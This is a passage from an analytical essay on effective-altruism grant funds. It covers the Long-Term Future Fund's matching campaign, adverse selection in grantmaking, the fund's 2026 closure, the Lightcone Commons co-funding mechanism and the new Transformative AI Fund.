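A $1,000 gift would then put $3,000 into the LTFF, including $2,000 from Open Philanthropy. Whether it did three times as much good depended on how Open Philanthropy would otherwise have used its share. If that money would have achieved nothing, the donor could take credit for the full $3,000 of grants. If it would have gone to the LTFF anyway, or to equally good projects, the donor had added only $1,000 worth. If a dollar of Open Philanthropy's alternative spending does v times as much good as a dollar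 of marginal LTFF grants, the gift is worth $1,000 + $2,000 × (1 − v). This is $2,000 when v is a half and less than $1,000 when v is more than one, so Parikh and Zhang's range of "between 1x and 3x" holds only if the foundation's other grants were no better than the LTFF's.

The value of a gift also depended on whether other donors would have used up the capped match. Donors to the LTFF claimed all $3.5 million by giving $1.75 million. If later donors would have used up the match anyway, an earlier $1,000 gift drew no additional money from Open Philanthropy and was worth about $1,000. For the EAIF, by contrast, Tom (2024) told donors in *EA Infrastructure Fund Ask Us Anything (January 2024)* that about $2 million of the match would probably go unused without their help. The EA Infrastructure Fund's *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund March 2024* (2024) reported that about $1 million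 in gifts had qualified by the end, so Open Philanthropy owed about $2 million, or 57% of what it had offered.

The match was an odd route to independence, because Open Philanthropy supplied two-thirds of all matched money. For the LTFF, that was a larger share than the 40% of 2022. But other donors now decided how much the foundation gave. Open Philanthropy also continued to support EA Funds' operating costs. In December 2023, it made two grants totalling $5,026,513 to cover both those costs and the two funds' grantmaking.

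### Projects that other funders had turned down

Other funders may have had good reasons for leaving a project unfunded. In *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, Linch Zhang (2023) warned new donors that an unusual number of the projects others had passed over would have deserved rejection. His anonymised examples came mostly from the LTFF. One academic had presented a common line of research as new, which Zhang discovered only by asking a scientist in a neighbouring field. Another applicant had spent an earlier grant without producing any results or explaining why. Some donors told an LTFF manager that they had backed projects because they were sure the LTFF would fund them and they could pay faster. The LTFF had already rejected several of those projects.

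Donors seldom hear about such rejections. Zhang thought publishing the reasons would often be unwise or unethical, because they may include confidential information and because publicity might deter good applicants.

Suppose, in another invented example, that 30% of projects deserve funding, and that each funder accepts 70% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. After one rejection, the chance that a project is good falls from 30% to about 14%. After a second, independent rejection, it falls to about 6%. But if the first funder refused only because it had run out of money, its refusal is no evidence against the project. A commenter on Zhang's post made the same distinction. The distinction suggests that the LTFF's rejections became weaker evidence against a project in 2023, because the rising threshold excluded projects that the managers would earlier have approved and that another donor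 might have wanted to see.

Austin, from the funding platform Manifund, doubted that avoiding bad projects deserved much effort, since a startup investor can afford 99 failures if the hundredth company becomes Facebook. Jeff Kaufman replied that such an investor can lose only the investment, whereas a bad grant can do harm, for example by paying someone combative to represent the field in public. Austin accepted this but thought the need for screening depended on how common and how large the benefits and harms were. If 100 projects include one worth +1,000, four worth −100 and 95 worth nothing, funding all of them yields +600. With two at +1,000, three at −1,000 and the rest at zero, it yields −1,000, and careful screening becomes essential. He guessed that reality was closer to the first case, and that the best projects often look unpromising. He gave the example of Manifold, a prediction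 market that two funders had turned down before a third supported it. Nobody in the discussion had data on how often grants in this field do harm, so both men were relying on intuition.

Scott Alexander, a blogger who also runs a grants programme, suggested a private channel where grantmakers could ask one another about applicants. Zhang was already working on one, and the LTFF had been exchanging information with a team at Open Philanthropy for about a year. The commenter Yellow objected that every reason not to publish a negative judgement is also a reason not to share it privately, where the applicant cannot answer it. Yellow wanted funders to make serious accusations publicly and otherwise to judge applicants for themselves. Zhang mostly agreed about work that anyone can read, but wanted funders to share expert advice that others might not think to seek, as well as concerns about character.

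Sharing verdicts also weakens the policy of independence. If the second funder in the example copies the first, its rejection adds no information, and a good project loses a chance at funding. Zhang recognised that closely coordinated funders are more likely to make the same mistakes. He described a case in which another grantmaker funded a project while he was still looking into worrying signs about the applicant. The other grantmaker apparently hadn't made the same checks, but none of his worries came true.

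The opposite doubt is that somebody else would have paid for the same projects. In their appeal, Zhang and Parikh listed some of the LTFF's notable grants, including $316,000 for SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors. They admitted that any one of these projects would quite probably have found money elsewhere. Longview Philanthropy's fund, which Giving What We Can recommended equally, was also open about this. Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, reported that many of its grants went to projects that would otherwise have found funding. Donors to the LTFF needed it to find the rarer good projects that other funders would refuse or overlook for reasons unrelated to quality.

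### The defence of December 2024

Linch (2024) argued in *A Qualitative Case for LTFF* that the fund did four things that nobody else did comprehensively: it paid for early AI safety research outside the large laboratories, helped people change careers, supported voices independent of AI companies, and moved quickly into new or strange areas. Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants tended to range from the high hundreds of thousands of dollars to the low millions. A new programme at Schmidt Futures, another large philanthropy, excluded research on catastrophic risks. Schemes run by governments and AI companies were often short-lived or had high minimum grants. Manifund accepted small projects, but it discussed them all publicly and could not guarantee that any funder would read them.

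These are the sort of barriers Shulman's argument required, because a minimum grant size excludes small projects regardless of their quality. Zhang's survey left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund and some European funders because he knew less about them.

The case for funding career changes was already weakening. Zhang welcomed the growth of training courses and of MATS (formerly SERI MATS), and expected to make fewer grants to beginners. Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who gave to the LTFF by default, asked why it shouldn't leave most of this work to Open Philanthropy, which had its own early-career programme. The LTFF still had a role after training, since more than two-thirds of each MATS cohort usually applied to it for money to continue. Its earlier support for MATS is also decent evidence for funding projects early, though another funder might have stepped in.

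When asked which controversial projects the LTFF would consider and Open Philanthropy would not, Habryka suggested campaigns to pause AI development, a right-leaning AI think tank, research on digital sentience, copies of *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, and Atlas, a programme for teenagers, but stressed that he was guessing. Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy had funded Atlas. Habryka answered that the foundation's priorities had changed drastically in the past year or two. If he was right, a project could become neglected even if no one thought less of it, which is a good reason to have a second funder.

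The most interesting test is work on sparse autoencoders, a method for finding interpretable features inside language models. The LTFF had given Logan Smith $40,000 every six months for two years, and had also funded Hoagy Cunningham, first author of the resulting paper. Anthropic later published similar research that attracted much more attention. In the fund's 2024 payout report, Zhang and colleagues counted the work on this method, including Anthropic's, among the most meaningful advances of 2023. They also reported a senior researcher's objection that Anthropic's version was far more valuable, because only it gave others enough evidence to build on. Zhang said he lacked the expertise to settle this. He believed Anthropic had since hired some of the independent researchers the fund had supported. Those hires would be a success for early funding, but they would do little for the aim of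 keeping researchers independent of AI companies.

Zhang's estimate of how much money the Long-Term Future Fund needed doesn't help a donor judge what an extra donation would achieve. He argued that the fund needed well over $1 million a year, because $1 million pays for about ten person-years of work, roughly the least that could sustain its main functions. But the fund had recently been spending nearly $6 million a year, and the case for the first million is little guide to the value of a seventh. Zhang acknowledged that a complete case would need cost-effectiveness estimates and comparisons with other charities. In November, the fund had given donors more relevant information by describing nine fictionalised grants at or near its funding threshold. They ranged from $6,000 for a weekend project on interpreting language models to $175,000 for three years of doctoral research, and included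 $105,000 for work on screening orders of synthetic DNA. One reader complained that the list didn't show which of them had passed.

### The Infrastructure Fund's changing needs

The 2023 appeal estimated that the EAIF could usefully spend $800,000 a month. From mid-June 2023 to March 2024 the fund granted $1.39 million, or about $146,000 a month, and it still had about $2.3 million in reserve when it reported these figures. Lack of money can explain only part of the difference. The fund was also reconsidering its strategy and moving away from projects that recruited for a single cause.

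By November 2024 the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF) had $3.3 million. Harri Besceli, one of the fund's managers, told donors in *EAIF isn't currently funding constrained* (hbesceli, 2024) that more money would not change its immediate decisions. A commenter found it odd that EA Poland was short of money while the fund that supports such groups had plenty. Besceli replied that most of the projects the EAIF turned down would do some good, but less than the same money could do outside the fund's area. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) lowered its threshold for grants when donations rose, but by Besceli's account the EAIF would let its reserves grow instead.

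A year later, when Besceli (2025) appealed for donations, the EAIF had made 34 grants worth $2.4 million since January, compared with 40 grants worth $1.4 million in all of 2024. Spending rose only because the average grant doubled, to about $71,000. The fund had $1.3 million left and expected to grant another $400,000 by the end of the year. That would bring its 2025 spending to $2.8 million and leave $900,000, so it would need $1.9 million in new donations to spend as much in 2026.

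Besceli expected the fund to support much the same mix of projects in 2026 as before, whether it granted $1 million or $4 million. In 2024, 29% of the money went to services and infrastructure, 26% to effective altruism groups and 18% to research. A donor could tell from this what kinds of project the money would support, but not how far the fund would have to lower its standards to spend the fourth million.

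## Why the Long-Term Future Fund closed in 2026 and what replaced it

EA Funds rejoined the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) on 1 July 2025, and CEA set out to find a full-time leader for each fund. Its model was the Animal Welfare Fund, whose full-time chair, Karolina Sarek, had published a three-year strategy and begun looking for projects as well as waiting for applications. That fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, up from about $3 million a year, according to CEA. The other three funds were in "maintenance mode" until CEA could hire people to run them.

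Loïc Watine, who came from the research nonprofit Innovations for Poverty Action, took charge of EA Funds in January 2026. He valued part-time managers for their expertise and contacts, but thought a fund also needed someone to write a strategy, win donors' trust and seek out applicants. He acknowledged that some applicants had waited too long for decisions. The Animal Welfare Fund's growth is encouraging but limited evidence for his view. It shows that a fund with a full-time chair can raise a lot more money, but not that the extra grants were as good as the earlier ones. In 2017, Hoffman had similarly criticized judging GiveWell by the money it moved.

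The global health fund fits the small-grant strategy least, because it follows GiveWell's recommendations instead of looking for any neglected small projects. Watine was interested in whether the fund could do more, but did not think this was urgent. One forum commenter replied that donors who wanted to give to GiveWell could do so directly. The commenter argued that GiveWell now moves so much money that it often passes over small charities, and that those charities had no equivalent of the LTFF to apply to.

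Early in 2026, CEA said it expected to relaunch the LTFF with a new name and scope, and by spring it was recruiting a full-time leader for that work. So some change in who ran the fund was already expected when its managers announced in August that they were leaving.

### Why the managers left

Since 2017 the LTFF had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of about $42,000 each. Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gave his reasons for closing it in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), and noted that the other managers might not agree with all his reasons.

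One reason the LTFF closed was that many more funders now supported AI safety. Few others made such grants when it began, but by 2026 several ran large programmes for technical research, policy, training and career changes. Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, for example, supported 18 organisations in its first nine months and can pay to start new ones. Coefficient Giving expected to make about $1 billion of AI grants in 2026 from its main donors' foundation alone, a rate that would match the LTFF's lifetime total in about two weeks.

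The managers also had other work that seemed more valuable to them. Habryka had just started Lightcone Commons, a platform where several funders choose grants together, and Parikh hoped it would help many new AI safety projects begin.

Parikh's last reason is the most relevant to the fund's purpose. Some of the grants he was most excited about went to individuals or for-profit companies, or paid for work close to politics. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time and carried legal or reputational risk for CEA. Over time, he wrote, he found himself "shaping what I was willing to consider around CEA's operational realities". He thought CEA's caution was reasonable but did not want to work within it.

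This friction was not new, as CEA had declined one of the committee's recommendations in 2019. The LTFF had loosened its ties to Open Philanthropy in 2023, but it still had to answer to its parent organisation, which also had a reputation to protect. Formal independence from the largest donor helps a fund less if its parent organisation finds the same grants awkward. Parikh said such grants remained within the successor fund's scope and that CEA was working on faster ways to handle them.

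He did not want to hand the LTFF's name to a new team. He argued that the fund's record mostly reflected the judgement of particular people, and that donors should judge the new team on its own results. This is fair to donors, but it also means they can learn little about the replacement from the LTFF's nine years of grants.

### How the remaining money was divided

The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Parikh set aside about $2.8 million for existing applications and other projects within the fund's scope, with the old managers still making the final decisions. The other $0.9 million or so went to the new Transformative AI Fund (TAIF). Most of the $2.8 million was to pass through Lightcone Commons. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) lists the LTFF as contributing about $2 million to a first round of $15 million to $25 million.

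Each funder on the platform ranks the projects it wants to support and says how much each project should get before the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. A funder can also rank evaluators in the same way and let their lists direct its money. When two funders want to fund the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose the LTFF has $2 million and another funder has $5 million. The LTFF thinks a project should get up to $140,000, and the other funder thinks it should get up to $70,000. The LTFF pays $20,000 of the first $70,000 and the other funder pays $50,000. The LTFF then pays the next $70,000 alone.

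Habryka's provisional list of funders came to about $24 million, including $10 million from Jaan Tallinn, on condition that others gave as much, and about $5 million from Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune Coefficient Giving was set up to give away. If all of them wanted the same $50,000 project, the LTFF would pay only about $4,000. That would leave it more money for projects that few others liked, which is roughly what a fund for overlooked work should support. Under this rule, funders have a reason to leave a popular project off their lists and let others pay for it, especially since they can simulate the split before committing. As a safeguard, Habryka would let the others respond whenever one funder changes its allocation, and would end a round only when every funder approves its own final list.

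Nobody on the platform can veto a project, so one keen evaluator whom a funder trusts is enough to get it funded. This avoids the bias towards compromise in the LTFF's averaged scores, but it removes a check on the kind of bad projects Zhang had warned about in 2023. Evaluators can at least read and criticise one another's reasons.

It is also slow. Someone who applied the day after the August deadline would wait about five months for a recommendation, and funders then have two months to pay. To fill the gap, funders can give trusted people a budget for immediate grants. If the next round also supports the project, the first part of the project's award repays that budget. Habryka planned to announce the first recommendations around 23 October 2026, but the organisers do not seem to have published any results by early December.

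Habryka was an LTFF manager, the founder of the platform and one of its evaluators. Parikh was also an evaluator, and ran both the LTFF and another contributor, the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. Lightcone normally charges funders a 5% fee, of which evaluators get 2 percentage points. It waived the whole fee on the LTFF's money to avoid any appearance of a conflict of interest, which saved $100,000 on $2 million. A commenter on Parikh's announcement approved of the waiver but said the greater danger was bias in choosing grant recipients, since many would be friends or former colleagues of the people choosing them. The commenter thought this was inevitable in such a small field, and acceptable if everyone recognised it.

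That seems right, but a general admission of it is not enough. Participating funders can read almost all the evaluations, but the people who had donated to the LTFF are not on the platform. Unless the managers publish their reasons for each grant and their connections to the recipient, those donors will have less information than they had in April 2019, when Habryka told readers that he lived with one of the applicants.

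### The case for the Transformative AI Fund

EA Funds opened the TAIF on 11 August 2026 under Lowe Lundin, who had led AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation and earlier worked on AI in venture capital. Lundin's argument starts from a May 2026 essay in which Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that AI wealth could add $37 billion to $100 billion a year to what donors intend to give. She expected much of the early money to fund efforts to make the arrival of advanced AI go well.

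Donors on that scale would need organisations that could use the money to hire people and run projects, but Lundin thought AI safety had too few of them. The field had many courses and fellowships for developing people, and much less to help anyone start an organisation.

Lundin acknowledged that good founders are rare, but argued that the number who try depends partly on what they have to give up. Most would have to leave a safe job for months of uncertain fundraising. A first grant of $25,000 can determine whether a pilot happens, and many large funders do not make grants that small. Because organisations take time to grow, Lundin wanted to make these grants before the money arrived. He cited Coefficient Giving's decision to raise its 2026 support for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, partly to create opportunities for later donors.

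The claim about small grants is the easiest to check with arithmetic. Luke Muehlhauser, who works on AI grants at Coefficient Giving, said in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (lukeprog, 2026) that a new grantmaker there would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. That is about $15,000 per working hour, compared with the $1,000 or more that Shulman cited in 2016. At the newer rate, a grantmaker could spend less than two hours on a $25,000 application, which is a good reason to leave it to someone else even if the project is good.

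It is harder to show that new organisations are what the field lacks. Scott Alexander, replying to Muehlhauser, named five established groups that he thought could each use another $10 million. Muehlhauser answered that a group able to spend more money well might still fall below his foundation's standard, be looking for other donors, or be waiting for his staff to review it. Even so, five grants of that size would total only 5% of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI that year. Existing organisations can probably use more money now, but not tens of billions.

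A large foundation can also create organisations itself. Muehlhauser's team increasingly did this by identifying a gap, recruiting a founder and helping the new project start. Lundin thought this worked well for ideas funders already had, but that they would find projects nobody had thought to ask for through an open application form. The LTFF's early support for the MATS training programme is some evidence for Lundin's view. Neither gave figures for how often a first small grant leads to a lasting organisation.

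The TAIF's grants are typically between $10,000 and $150,000 and rarely exceed $300,000, according to EA Funds' *Transformative AI Fund*. It is narrower than the LTFF because it supports work on biological and nuclear risks only where they involve AI. Its $0.9 million in seed money would cover 36 grants of $25,000 or six of $150,000. That would be a small budget for a full-time staff. If Lundin and the associate he was hiring took a year to spend it, they would allocate about $225 per hour of work. Lundin said the fund could use several times as much money, and it will need that much to justify the new team.

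Lundin promised quarterly reports that give totals by cause and grant size and explain selected grants. Grants that need privacy would appear only in the totals. He declined to promise response times before the team could meet them. The first report is due before the end of 2026. He asked donors to judge the fund by its reports instead of its launch announcement.

### Whether the expected money is arriving

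Much of the wealth now exists. In November 2026 the AI company Anthropic listed its shares at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reported that the company's seven co-founders had said they would give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at that price. The company also planned to put 5% of its shares, about $75 billion, into a public benefit fund. About half of its employees take part in donation matching, according to *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026). But many of them cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

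It is less clear how much of this will reach AI safety organisations, especially small ones. Anthropic said that its own safety research would continue inside the company and that the public benefit fund would make other kinds of giving possible, and suggested dealing with AI's effects on jobs as one use. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, has already awarded $40.5 million to 208 community organisations across the United States in its first large programme, according to its *Update on the People-First AI Fund*. These grants averaged about $195,000, but they were not for reducing catastrophic risks.

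The consultancy Geneva Global doubted that the wave would be as transformative as people hoped. In *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), it compared the excitement to earlier hopes for the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth, and for the money in donor-advised funds. The news site Transformer reported in *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* that organisations that might benefit also remembered FTX's collapse. They had reason to be careful, because an organisation that starts on a $25,000 grant in 2026 and finds no larger donor in 2027 would face the same funding shortage that the LTFF's applicants did after the collapse.

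Lundin's case does not depend entirely on Anthropic's employees, though. Coefficient Giving's roughly $1 billion was for grants in 2026, and Muehlhauser said dozens of other philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions on AI safety and governance over several years. The greater doubt is whether enough of this money will come from donors with differing views, or whether most new organisations will again depend on one foundation.

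### Part-time and full-time grantmakers

Parikh and Muehlhauser disagreed about what it would take to spend the extra money well. Muehlhauser wanted many more full-time grantmakers, and said that when his team hired one fewer, millions of dollars usually went unspent for another year. Parikh cared more about whether people could notice and act on important ideas that others underrated. He did not think a shortage of assessors' time was the main obstacle to spending billions well.

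He doubted that full-time grantmaking develops this ability. Full-time grantmakers spend little time building organisations or doing technical work, and few know any one area deeply enough to back an unfashionable idea with confidence. Their past commitments also make it harder to change direction. The LTFF had therefore relied mostly on people who spent most of their time doing the sort of work it funded. By contrast, MacAskill argued in 2017 for leaving the research to a few specialists.

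But at Parikh's own fund, part-time work had meant slow answers and little evaluation of past grants. Habryka had earlier explained that few competent people wanted to make grants full-time. A part-time recruit took as much effort to vet as a full-time one and did perhaps a quarter of the work. Parikh himself wrote that dedicated staff helped greatly in working through small grants. His doubts apply more to choosing among unfamiliar ideas than to answering applicants promptly, and the TAIF's promise of speed and reliability is mainly about answering promptly. With Parikh as its adviser, the fund may keep some of the old managers' knowledge, though one adviser can't replace a committee working in the field.

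Alexander objected that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for which he had sometimes worked, hired knowledgeable people for a month or two and directed millions of dollars. If that worked, he could not see why Coefficient Giving was so short of staff. Muehlhauser replied that those evaluators mostly responded to applications, while his team spent much of its time on strategy and finding founders.

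Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that about 50 grantmakers served a field of 1,400 people. That is 28 people per grantmaker, or about three organisations if a typical one has ten people, and he thought each grantmaker should be able to handle more. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that 1,400 was probably too low, and that the relevant number was how many people could join the field if someone funded them. That number is a better measure in principle, but nobody knows it, so the calculation is only weak evidence.

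In June 2025 the head of the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that had run out of money, criticized both sorts of grantmaker on more basic grounds. He looked up the AI safety grantmaking staff of five major funders, including the LTFF, and found almost nobody with experience at a philanthropy outside effective altruism, and nobody who had made grants at one. He also objected that the funders had no detailed written criteria. He had spent five years helping American counties award homelessness grants, where applicants could see in advance how many points they would earn for each result, such as up to eight for providing the number of apartments they had promised.

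The LTFF had rejected his group in 2024 with a standard letter, so he had a personal reason to complain but also direct knowledge of the process. When he asked for the fund's criteria, one manager replied that no functional fund in the world had formal ones, which contradicted his own experience. He said the LTFF's scores merely turned a subjective judgement into a number.

His remedy would work less well for AI safety than for housing. A county can count apartments, but he acknowledged that a funder may never learn whether a paper on AI policy reduced the risk of a catastrophe. Points for papers or meetings could also reward applicants for producing more of them. He answered that a funder can add measures of quality and overrule the total score, provided it writes down why. Written reasons would have helped the LTFF even if the scores predicted nothing, because reviewers could later have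 compared each manager's reasons with what happened. Lundin promised to explain the TAIF's grants after making them, but did not publish a scoring system for applicants to use beforehand.

### What donors could do next

Giving What We Can had recommended the LTFF since 2023, but decided that its evaluation could not carry over to a fund with a new team and a different scope. Longview was closing its Emerging Challenges Fund too, so Giving What We Can lost both of its recommended funds for reducing catastrophic risks at about the same time. *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* reports that Giving What We Can approached eight possible replacements and found only one ready for evaluation, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy. EA Funds agreed to an evaluation of the TAIF in early 2027. By then the fund will have been making grants for about half a year, long enough to examine how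 it chooses them but too short to see the results of many of them.

Large donors have had an easier time. Lightcone Commons is open to anyone giving away at least $100,000 a year, and Longview offers its report on the Frontier AI Fund to people considering gifts above that amount. A donor with $1,000 can use neither, but can give to the TAIF now, without an outside evaluation, or to Giving What We Can's pooled fund. Starting in October 2026, Giving What We Can plans to hold at least part of what the pooled fund receives until it finishes its evaluations, so a gift made that month might not reach a project until the following spring. If it found none of the candidates good enough, its own researchers would choose where to send the money.
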